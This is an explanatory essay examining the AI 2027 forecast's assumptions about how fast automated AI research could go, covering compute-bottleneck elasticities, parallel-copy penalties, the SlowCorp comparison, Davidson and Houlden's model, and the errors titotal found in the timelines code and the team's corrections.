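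One step in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast implicitly assumes that extra labour can speed up research without limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated from polls about having a tenth of the compute by assuming that every further tenfold cut would slow research by the same proportion, which is equivalent to an elasticity of exactly 1. If the elasticity were 0.7, with *α* chosen so that a tenth of the compute still meant 0.4 times the speed, a staff working 30 times faster would make research 6.4 times faster, compared with 7.7 under the original assumption. These results are so close that it would be hard to distinguish the two elasticities using polls about a tenfold change. But with an elasticity of 0.7, extra labour could never push the speedup above 19, and the forecast reaches 21 in its next step, when it adds 30 times as many workers.

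A ceiling on the speedup would greatly lengthen the takeoff. If research could never go more than 25 times faster than humans alone, the 114 years of human-only work that the forecast places after the superhuman AI researcher would take about four and a half years instead of less than six months. With a ceiling of 5, the whole takeoff would take about 24 years. In practice, the company would buy more chips in that time, and chip production would largely determine the pace.

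### Two opposite estimates from company data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI companies themselves. Their model assumes that a company minimizes the cost of its research, so it uses more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to staff. The elasticity is the size of this response, so an elasticity of 2 means that a 1% fall in the relative price of compute raises compute per employee by about 2%.

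The data cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The main calculation gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour can easily replace compute, and scarce compute puts no ceiling on the speedup.

The other calculation covers the case where useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. It replaces total research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers do not speed up research without more frontier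 experiments, and even a multiplier of 5 is impossible.

Both results come from the same history, in which computing became much cheaper and companies used far more of it per employee. In the first calculation, companies appear to have replaced labour with chips. In the second, each experiment also became much bigger, so companies needed all the extra compute just to keep running the same number.

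Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much compute each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

They also see a reason to doubt the first estimate. If it were correct, adding training compute to the calculation shouldn't change the answer, but it does. This test is weak evidence, though, because they calculated research compute from training compute. The added variable is already part of the ratio they are trying to explain, so the answer could easily change even if the first model were right.

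The other data have problems too. The headcounts include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company was using.

When Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculations in different ways, the second estimate always stayed close to zero or below it, but the first was less stable. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could well be below 1. It fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 would again put a ceiling on the speedup. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would put that ceiling at roughly 300, which allows a multiplier of 250 but not 2,000.

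Even perfect data from 2014 to 2024 would leave some doubt about an AI takeoff, because chips became more plentiful relative to researchers during those years. A takeoff would suddenly make researchers far more plentiful relative to chips, and companies have no experience of that.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson published his answer to the objection the day after AI 2027 came out, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He had heard that economists' estimates of *ρ* range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speedup to between about 2 and 100. He gives several reasons not to apply them to AI research:

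- Economists usually estimate *ρ* from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. A takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude.
- Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because producers need time to find methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Very fast AIs might reorganise research in days or weeks.
- The estimates cover having more workers, but the AIs would also be smarter and think faster.
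- AI has several possible routes to improvement, including better scaffolds and better data, and perhaps only one of them has to avoid the compute shortage.

The last argument works only if a single route can take AI to superintelligence. If scaffolds alone could double research speed and then ran out of improvements, the company would again have to wait for experiments.

Davidson also argues that the number of experiments matters, rather than the amount of compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Sceptics can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter. More efficient algorithms don't allow more of these experiments, because they improve the largest models and the experiments by the same factor.

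He replies that if this were right, algorithmic progress would have slowed over the past decade. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against an elasticity of zero, but a weaker one against a moderate shortage, because the number of researchers also grew and could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

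Davidson bases his own estimate mainly on the argument that the ceilings seem too low. He finds it implausible that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than 10-fold, and somewhat implausible that the speedup would be less than 30-fold. He draws on conversations with AI researchers and on many of the same ways to save compute that Kokotajlo and Lifland list. He concludes that *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity between 0.83 and 1.

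This adds less independent support for the AI 2027 multipliers than it seems to. Davidson refers readers to Kokotajlo and Lifland's then unpublished forecast for more on the possible speedups, and cites their survey of eight friends. Kokotajlo and Lifland refer readers to Davidson on experiment compute.

Davidson's range puts the ceiling anywhere from 32 to infinity. He writes that this makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but it makes a noticeable difference to the multiplier of 25. With a thousand times as much labour and equal weights, research would go about 10 times faster if the ceiling were 32, and about 32 times faster if there were no ceiling.

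Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI will most likely get from superhuman coders to superintelligence within a year on a fixed hardware supply. These are different events, so the probabilities aren't directly comparable. But Davidson, whom Kokotajlo and Lifland cite on compute shortages, is clearly less confident of very fast progress than they are.

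### Better taste as a substitute for chips

Research taste gives AI a way past the ceiling. If a company learns *q* times as much from each experiment, its chips do the work of *q* times as many chips. In the formula, *K* becomes *qK*, and the ceiling becomes

*q* × *α*^(1/*ρ*).

The ceiling on the speedup rises in direct proportion to taste, however low the elasticity is, so Kokotajlo and Lifland's reply to Amdahl's law also works here. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as equally good, so their results can't rule this out.

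With an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weights, the speedup ceiling for researchers no better than today's is 5. To raise it to 25, AIs would need five times the research taste of the company's current staff. A ceiling of 250 would require 50 times, and 2,000 would require 400 times.

The forecast's figures fall somewhat short of this. According to the survey, superhuman AI researchers would have about 1.8 times the taste of the existing staff. The next two milestones multiply research speed by 10 and then by 8. Even if better taste accounts for all of that, the ceilings on the speedup are about 9, 90 and 730, each a little over a third of the forecast's multiplier. With an elasticity of about 0.8 instead, the same gains in taste would put all three ceilings above the multipliers. So the compute objection seriously threatens the forecast if AI research resembles manufacturing, but a modestly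 higher elasticity would answer it, provided that taste improves as much as predicted.

Greenblatt expects it to improve even more. In his exchange with Newman, he wrote that much better taste and perfect implementation could make a fixed amount of compute over 100 times more useful. He thought the median employee of an AI company is probably 10 times worse at using compute than the best one. If an AI surpassed the best employee by twice that gap, a naive extrapolation would make it 100 times better than the best (10 × 10).

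Kokotajlo and Lifland made the same extrapolation from a gap of 3.25 and got a factor of about 10. Greenblatt's figure would raise their multiplier from 250 to 2,500. Neither figure comes from measuring what researchers achieve with the same chips.

Like Kokotajlo and Lifland, Greenblatt saw no sign of returns slowing down within the human range. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite studies in which AI systems were better than human experts, in some situations, at parts of this skill, namely predicting which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. This makes superhuman taste more believable, but predicting results more accurately is different from making 10 or 100 times as much progress per experiment.

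Choosing experiments better can save only the compute that poor choices waste. If one experiment in ten currently leads to an improvement, an AI that always picked the right one would make the same chips ten times as productive. To gain more, it would have to design more informative or smaller experiments, or think of better ideas than any the company has now. All of these seem possible, but a large gain from better selection doesn't guarantee a large gain from the others.

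### Whether small experiments predict large ones

Much of the dispute is about whether experiments on small models show what will work in a huge one. If they do, researchers can use less compute per experiment; otherwise they need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and the supply of chips limits the speedup much more tightly.

Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They accept that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion (their term for AI compressing years of progress into months or less), but they don't know whether experiments have to grow this way.

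Researchers can already make some predictions from very small models by using scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the compute used to train a model and how well it performs. But some of the most important improvements are hard to spot at small scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains with a lot of training compute but relatively small ones with little. A company that tested it only on tiny models could have badly underestimated it.

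This also affects estimates of *r*. According to Chan and colleagues, existing estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, so they may credit software with gains that were possible only because of more chips. If so, *r* would be lower with compute fixed. Chan and colleagues also mention possible errors in the other direction, such as leaving out improvements to models after their initial training. Kokotajlo and Lifland's reply to Epoch depends on *r* staying well above 1, so it is subject to the same uncertainty.

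Research from autumn 2026 has not resolved the question. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) present a series of models in which AI improves its own algorithms, and list experiment compute as one of several possible bottlenecks. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more chips or staff if each one-point rise on Epoch's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since the launch of coding agents, though they think it has been increasing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour in research, and leaves the other uses of compute to future work.

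Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AIs that do research. With those figures, researchers would not have to assume that every company has always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. Whitfill and Wu also say they plan randomised trials to measure directly how well labour can replace compute.

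## How much thousands of parallel copies add

A company with 30 times as many researchers would not progress 30 times faster, partly because chips are scarce and partly because the researchers would duplicate each other's work. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* suggested that 1,000 AI research groups might just find the same 20 insights 50 times over. The commenter also expected the work of managing the groups and combining their results to grow faster than the number of groups.

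Some steps also have to follow others. A team can't design its next experiment until it has understood the last one, however many people it has. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of engineers improving a robot factory. They have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over, and adding staff can't eliminate the time this takes. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run tests in parallel, so the essay treats tools for dividing up work as a separate input to progress. Until those tools improve, a project can use only a limited amount of effort at once.

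Lambert's point about human supervision also applies to parallel copies, because programmers who use AI agents often find that twice as much work takes roughly twice as long to specify and check. Copies of one AI will also tend to overlook the same things.

### Measuring the loss with an exponent

A simple formula for these diminishing returns is

*speedup* = (*number of workers*)^*λ*,

where the number of workers is a multiple of the original staff. If *λ* is 1, twice as many workers make twice as much progress, and if it is 0, extra workers add nothing.

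Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that 30 times as many workers would make research 3 times faster. This implies a *λ* of log 3 / log 30, or about 0.32, so each doubling of the workforce would make research about 25% faster. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses 0.3. In a simpler illustration by Davidson, three times as many researchers make research 1.5 times faster, which implies 0.37. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model uses an exponent of 0.5, a square root, to convert extra coders into faster ones.

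| Assumption | *λ* | 30 times the workers | 1,000 times the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, whole research process | 0.30 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, whole research process | 0.32 | 3 | 9.3 |
| Davidson's illustration, whole research process | 0.37 | 3.5 | 13 |
| December 2025 model, coding labour only | 0.50 | 5.5 | 32 |

The square root implies a larger gain from extra copies, but the December model applies it before accounting for scarce compute. The other exponents already include that constraint. Davidson and Houlden, for example, multiply 0.6 for the difficulty of working in parallel by 0.5 for labour's share in research.

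The AI 2027 takeoff forecast also makes it possible to separate the effect of more workers from that of faster workers. In the forecast, making workers 30 times faster gives a speedup of 7, while having 30 times as many workers gives a speedup of 3. At the rate implied by the first figure, a speedup of 3 would take workers who are about seven times faster, so having 30 times as many workers is worth about as much as making the original staff seven times faster. This implies an exponent of 0.56 on the number of workers, between the December model's 0.5 and Davidson and Houlden's 0.6.

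These figures are close together, but none of them comes from measuring AI research. Davidson and Houlden write that they know of no good evidence for the value of *λ*. They let the exponent for the whole research process vary from 0.15 to 0.6, so the speedup from 1,000 times as many workers ranges from 3 to 63. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 90% interval of 1.5 to 6 for 30 times as many workers implies exponents from 0.12 to 0.53. In the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, one participant suggested 0.4 for labour alone. They said this was about the harshest penalty for parallel work they had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software engineering. With that exponent, 50 times as many workers would make research about five times as fast.

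The estimates for 1,000 times as many workers also assume that *λ* stays the same as the workforce grows. Under that assumption, the speedup rises without limit as workers are added. But if some steps must happen in order, as in Epoch's factory example, extra workers should eventually add nothing. The formula is therefore more reliable for 30 times as many workers than for 1,000.

The choice of exponent matters less for small gains. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for early 2026 was that AI helped coding at leading companies about as much as having 1.8 times as many software engineers. Under the square-root rule, that is equivalent to the existing engineers coding 1.34 times faster.

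### Why speed is worth more than numbers

A researcher who works 30 times faster does every step of the job faster, including steps that must happen in order. Waiting for experiments is the main limit on such a researcher, which is why Kokotajlo and Lifland reduce the 30 to 7. Extra researchers compete for the same chips, and they also can't start work that depends on something a colleague hasn't finished.

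The takeoff forecast adds the extra workers after the increase in speed, when experiment compute is already scarce. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore looked for ways more labour could get more from the same chips. Some, such as catching bugs and stopping experiments early, also apply to superhuman coders. The extra AIs could also design experiments and analyse results more carefully, or work on subjects that need few expensive experiments, such as theory, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and ways to test models. These are all plausible, but the speedup of 3 is a guess about their combined value.

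Davidson and Houlden's formula gives a similar split. Making workers 30 times faster speeds up research 5.5 times (30^0.5), while having 30 times as many workers speeds it up only 2.8 times, because of the penalty for working in parallel. Together they make research 15 times faster, compared with 21 times in the AI 2027 forecast.

Given the choice, a company would therefore prefer fewer, faster AIs. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect most of the AI researchers to produce about 400 tokens (pieces of text) a second, but they think the company might have a few specialised chips that can run a smaller group at up to 2,000. If the effects they estimate for the speed and number of AIs each follow a power law, halving the number and doubling the speed would make research about 19% faster.

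The forecast adds a factor of 2.5 for the quality of researchers. Quality differs from speed and numbers because better researchers can have ideas that their colleagues wouldn't, however many colleagues there are and however fast they work.

### Copies with the same blind spots

Kokotajlo and Lifland then reduce these gains because the copies lack diversity. They argue that a company would benefit more from raising all its researchers to the level of the best one than from replacing them with copies of that person, because any one person has weaknesses that others don't. They estimate that this lack of diversity roughly halves the pace of research, though their range is wide.

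Multiplying the threefold speedup from greater numbers by about 0.49 leaves a speedup of about 1.5. A workforce of near-identical AIs 30 times the size of the original staff would therefore progress only about 1.5 times as fast as a varied workforce of the original size, if both had the same speed and average ability.

Even a fairly low correlation between the copies' errors can make most of the extra copies redundant for some tasks. Suppose many AIs each estimate how useful an experiment will be, and the company takes the average. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, a standard statistical result implies that the average of 30 estimates is only as accurate as that of about eight independent ones. Even 1,000 estimates are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. Research involves much more than averaging opinions, so this example doesn't give a value for the penalty.

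A company could vary its AIs' instructions or train several different models. It is hard to know how much this would help, because models trained on similar data may still share many assumptions. The definition of a superhuman AI researcher requires expertise across specialities, but AIs can have that expertise and still approach problems in the same way.

One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* asked how a group of AIs would discover what none of them was thinking about. The commenter argued that people are good at looking at problems in new ways, and that current training may do little to encourage this ability. A respondent said that human organisations have blind spots too, and that AIs might overcome theirs more easily by coordinating better and experimenting on their own methods. The respondent conceded, however, that the first AIs to automate research fully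 might be less flexible than people and worse at noticing patterns, but make up for it with speed and knowledge.

### Imagining a slower company

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate the combined effect of speed, numbers and quality by comparing three imaginary companies with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
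|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Among the world's 100 best |
| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips multiplied by years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

A company with only a week represents one working 50 times more slowly, and a company with 50 years represents one working 50 times faster. The number of chips varies so that each company can do the same total amount of computing.

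Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less in its week than NormalCorp does in a year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its year or less. They argue that moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big an improvement as moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also make research at least 10 times faster. Their best guess is 20 times.

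They allow for diminishing returns to more staff by making SlowCorp's staff only 5 times smaller than NormalCorp's, while AutomatedCorp's is 50 times larger. This is equivalent to using a *λ* of about 0.7 for the 5-fold change and 0.3 for the 50-fold change, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both about 3. They also assume that AutomatedCorp has solved the diversity problem. The AI 2027 forecast's penalty for it would reduce their estimate from 20 to about 10.

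They acknowledge several other differences. People waste time getting started and switching between tasks, which matters more in a week than in a year. SlowCorp also loses its best people, which might hurt more than raising everyone else to their level would help. Companies may also have already balanced their spending on staff and chips, in which case moving far from that balance in either direction would be inefficient. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would grow much less wheat, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help.

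Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this last point matters much, because research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012. They also imagine aliens whose AI researchers are 50 times slower than ours. Our NormalCorp would look like AutomatedCorp to the aliens, who could doubt that researchers as fast as ours would help, for the same reasons we doubt that AutomatedCorp's would. Without specific evidence that extra labour stops being useful at about the human level, we should expect it to help us as much as it would help them.

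A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* argued that the comparison might mislead because SlowCorp hasn't adapted to having so little labour. It has 625,000 chips per researcher and a week to use them, but existing methods are designed for far more staff per chip, and some ordinary training runs take longer than a week. A company that had always had few, slow researchers would have automated more of its work and designed training runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by much less than a company that suddenly lost most of its labour. Part of SlowCorp's imagined slowdown therefore comes from the sudden change, and AutomatedCorp wouldn't gain a matching speedup. The commenter couldn't say how fast the better-adapted company would be, so the original guess of 10 is hard to correct.

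Another commenter thought faster AIs would mainly gain more time to think between experiments, and tentatively expected that extra thinking to bring quite sharply diminishing returns. People also learn research taste largely by running experiments, so a larger or faster staff with no more compute might not develop much more of it. The commenter who worried about duplicated insights accepted the comparison overall but preferred a speedup of 10 to 20 times.

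The thought experiment is useful for exposing inconsistent intuitions, but it doesn't show which ones to change. Someone confident that extra labour adds little could conclude that SlowCorp would do better than it first seems.

### Davidson and Houlden's model

An initial speedup doesn't determine how long takeoff lasts, because the AIs then improve themselves. Davidson and Houlden model this process with compute held constant. Better software provides more research labour, which improves the software further. Their model starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times faster, a capability they consider roughly comparable to AI 2027's superhuman coder.

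Three quantities largely determine the result. One is the initial speedup, which they put between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Most of the estimates they consider are higher, but they choose a cautious figure because earlier AIs would already have made the easiest improvements. Several of those estimates come from Kokotajlo and Lifland or from the same Forethought interviews that the takeoff forecast used, so the model isn't an independent check on the forecast's multipliers.

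Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, *r*. Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate of 1.4, based on the efficiency of computer vision models. They double it to 2.8 because better algorithms make models more capable as well as more efficient, and raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then reduce it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit ever-larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have fallen by the time AI automates research. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6.

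The last quantity is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They compare the compute needed to train such an AI with an estimate of the compute a human brain uses while learning, then guess how much more efficiently than a brain a system could learn. This leaves room for 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates, though they call this quantity a massive remaining uncertainty.

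Each doubling of software takes

2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

times as long as the one before, where *p* is the exponent of 0.3 for extra workers. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling is about 3% shorter than the last. But the model lowers *r* after every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limits of software.

With every input at its median, research starts at 8 times its recent pace, peaks at just over 9 times within three months, then slows. The first year brings about 26 doublings of software instead of the usual 4. That is 6.5 years of software progress, or a little over 3 years of total progress if software normally contributes half. When Davidson and Houlden vary the inputs, they find about a 60% chance of at least 3 years of total progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of at least 10 years.

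This is a very different path from a multiplier that climbs from 5 to 2,000. Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI 2027's median takeoff fits roughly 10 years of total progress into 13 months, and their model gives about a 20% chance of a faster takeoff. They say the conversion from milestones to years of progress is very approximate, but it puts AI 2027 towards the fast end of their range and not at an extreme.

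The low exponent for extra workers is one reason for the slower path. In the model, making software 1,000 times better is equivalent to having 1,000 times as many workers, which would make research 7.9 times faster if new ideas stayed as easy to find. But ideas also get harder to find, so at the median values research becomes only 1.4 times faster, even before software approaches its limits.

### Counting better researchers as more researchers

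Davidson and Houlden measure all software improvements in parallel copies. If an improvement lets a company run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, they count that as one doubling of software. If it makes the AI smarter or faster instead, they ask how many extra copies would have sped up research by the same amount. They estimate that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of the number of copies, based on figures of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity.

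This lets one number represent speed, quantity and quality, but it gives strange results for large gains in quality. In the AI 2027 forecast, going from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher makes research 10 times faster. With an exponent of 0.3, matching that speedup with copies alone would take about 2,000 times as many. Matching the whole jump to artificial superintelligence, an 80-fold speedup, would take about 2 million times as many. A company starting with the equivalent of 50,000 AI researchers would need more than 100 billion. It is hard to believe that any number of human-level researchers could replace a superintelligence, especially if they all had the same blind spots.

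Kokotajlo and Lifland object to a similar conversion, expressing new abilities as savings in compute. Their example of Magnus Carlsen also applies to copies, since many Carlsens together would still lose to the best chess programs. They prefer to forecast particular levels of ability alongside economic models, and are wary of relying heavily on equations to predict changes in quality. The December 2025 model accordingly treats research taste separately from the amount of coding labour.

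The conversion could still give a reasonable forecast. The model assumes that extra copies keep helping at the same rate as their number grows, which is unrealistic for literal copies. But if most of the "copies" represent smarter AIs, the model only needs further gains in intelligence to keep helping at a steady rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume something similar when they extend the gap between median and top researchers beyond the human range. Gains beyond that range might even help more, because an AI smarter than any previous researcher could easily find ideas that were out of reach for everyone before it.

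## June 2025: errors in the speedups assumed before a superhuman coder

AI can speed up research before it counts as a superhuman coder, which makes the superhuman coder arrive sooner. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast leaves out this earlier speedup because it starts on the day the superhuman coder arrives. The separate timelines forecast by Lifland and colleagues includes it, with a multiplier that starts near 1 in 2025 and rises to the superhuman coder's value as AI approaches that level.

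Lifland used 8.5 (80% interval 2.5 to 40) for that final value, and Jurkovic used 5.5 (2 to 20). Both drew on the takeoff forecast's estimate of 5 but chose higher values.

The timelines forecast uses two methods. The simpler one extends a trend in time horizons, the length of tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In early 2025, the leading public model could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Lifland and colleagues estimated that this length was doubling about every 4.5 months, and projected when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. (Lifland's median estimate of the required length was 10 years, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.) The more complex method starts when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps, such as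 working with huge codebases. Both methods estimate how many months of progress are needed at the 2024 pace, which the simulation then shortens to account for AI's help.

### Two curves from 1.1 to 8.5

Let *x* be the fraction of that distance already covered, *m*₁ the multiplier at the start and *m*₂ the superhuman coder's. The code set the multiplier to

*m*₁ × (*m*₂/*m*₁)^*x*.

Lifland had meant to use a curve that rises more slowly at first:

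1 + (*m*₁ − 1) × ((*m*₂ − 1)/(*m*₁ − 1))^*x*.

The second formula applies the exponential growth only to the part of the multiplier that comes from AI. With a multiplier of 1.1, AI adds 10% to the pace of human research, and with 8.5 it adds 750%. Lifland reasoned that doubling AI's contribution is about equally hard at any level, so going from 10% to 20% should take as much progress as going from 100% to 200%. The code instead doubled the whole multiplier, including the 1 that stands for the human researchers, so going from 1.1 to 2.2 took as much progress as going from 4 to 8, even though the first change raises AI's contribution from 10% to 120%.

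Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code gives a multiplier of √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06, while the intended formula gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. The next table shows the multipliers for the rest of the path. If algorithms again supply half of normal progress, the total pace is the average of the multiplier and 1.

| Share of the distance covered | Multiplier in the code | Intended multiplier | Total pace in the code | Intended total pace |
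|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 | 2.03 | 1.43 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 | 3.05 | 2.27 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 | 4.75 | 4.75 |

With Lifland's inputs, the distance was typically about 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Dividing each small piece of that distance by the total pace at that point and summing the results gives 31 months for the code's curve and 39 for the intended one. In this simplified case, the error moved the superhuman coder's predicted arrival nearly eight months earlier, even though both curves start and end at the same values.

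The final multiplier matters less. On the intended curve, replacing 8.5 with the takeoff forecast's 5 would add only about four months, because most of the progress occurs while the multiplier is well below 5.

### What the curve implied about the past

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the timelines model, partly about these early speedups. Titotal applied the formula to the years just before 2025. Nothing special happened to AI research in 2025, so a formula that describes how AI's help grows should also give sensible answers for those earlier years.

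With Jurkovic's inputs, titotal calculated that total progress in 2022 would have been only about 0.6 times the baseline pace, which would mean AI was progressing about 66% faster by 2025 than in 2022. But Jurkovic had written that AI tools were making algorithmic progress just 3 to 30% faster than without them. titotal found that the superhuman coder's multiplier would have to be 1.17 for the same formula to give a multiplier of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025.

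A multiplier below 1 means that AI was slowing research down, and the code's curve gets closer to zero the further back it goes. With Lifland's inputs, the code gives 0.40 at a point 30 months of progress before the start, while the intended formula gives 1.01 and can never fall below 1.

The code never ran the curve backwards, so these absurd values did not enter the forecast. But they came from the same mistake that made the multiplier rise too fast after 2025. The documentation would not have revealed the mistake, because it described the rate of progress as going "up exponentially from the starting rate to the ending rate", which is what the code did.

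Titotal found a mismatch between the labels in the text and what the code did. The forecast gave 45 to 50% weight to an "exponential" case, in which time horizons double at a constant rate. But the simulation applied the early speedups to every case, so the doublings accelerated even in this one. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that they should have made this clearer.

The speedups also had a large effect in the more complex method. Titotal ran the code with them switched off and found that Lifland's median moved four years later, while another reader who ran it found a delay of a little over two years.

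Titotal's other main criticisms were of the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially even without AI's help, a widely shared graph that had not come from the model, and a curve that was fitted to RE-Bench scores but not used in the simulation.

### The reply

Lifland replied in the comments on the critique on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted that the graph didn't represent the model's typical path, dropped one of the arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, and agreed that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model. They paid titotal $500 through their bounty for finding mistakes.

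He wrote, though, that the team had not had time to look closely at the early speedups, and that their overall effect seemed intuitively reasonable. He also thought the critique wouldn't move the team's median much, then edited the comment to say that it might. The team later found the interpolation error, and fixing it moved the median for the superhuman coder by about nine months, close to the eight months in the simplified example.

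Lifland had already corrected another part of the speedup calculation in May, following suggestions from Peter Johnson, who also received $500. In the simpler method, according to Lifland and colleagues, the largest of the May changes, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added 13 months, and all the May changes together moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029. The interpolation fix then moved it to November 2029. The diminishing-returns and interpolation fixes, which both corrected mistakes in how the model handled AI's help with research, account for about 22 of the 27 months of delay.

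The team gave its full response in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* in late 2025. They conceded "a few outright errors" but rejected the description of the model as bad, because the corrected version still gave about a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, down from 55%. They argued that this was high enough for people to prepare for it. They compared their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can be useful without predicting how a war would go.

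Titotal objected that nobody should base life decisions on a model that lacks strong theory or evidence. Lifland replied that people making such decisions can't avoid the question of how soon AI might change their work. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school, for example, has to take some view on it, even if only implicitly. He thought a flawed model combined with intuition was a better guide than intuition alone.

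This is a reasonable defence of building such models, but a weaker defence of the dates this model produced. Correcting the errors almost halved the probability for 2027 without any new evidence about AI. The remaining 30% also depends on the disputed assumption about faster-than-exponential growth, which the team now thought it should have given more weight.

They also checked the corrected curve against six people's estimates of the multiplier for earlier models, collected before they looked at the curve's results. The estimates counted GPT-2 as 1 and averaged 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of February 2025. The corrected curve matched the estimates much better than the old one had. This supports the correction, but the estimates are opinions, not measurements, and two of the six people were Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves.

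### Why the superhuman coder moved by five years

The team rebuilt the model in December 2025, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains why the forecast changed. With every input at Lifland's median, the original version of the simpler method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model predicted one in December 2031.

| Source of the delay | Approximate size |
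|---|---|
| Less benefit from AI's help before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mainly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Treating experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year |

The five-year delay applies to the version in which time horizons grow faster than exponentially. In the exponential version, the original date was September 2028, so the delay is only three and a quarter years.

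AI Futures Project gives two reasons for the first row. One is that the old model overestimated the speedup from AIs that were not yet superhuman coders. The interpolation bug caused half of the overestimate. The other half came from the intended formula, which still gave higher speedups than the new model.

The second reason is that software progress gets harder. The team had unknowingly assumed in the old model that it didn't, so a permanent twofold speedup would double the rate of software progress forever.

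A simple example shows how much difference it makes. Suppose that without AI, a company's total research effort to date doubles every year as the company grows, and each doubling brings one year of normal progress. AI then permanently doubles the amount of research the company does.

| Years after AI arrives | Progress without AI | With a 2x speedup, if progress gets no harder | With a 2x speedup, if each gain is harder |
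|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 11.0 |

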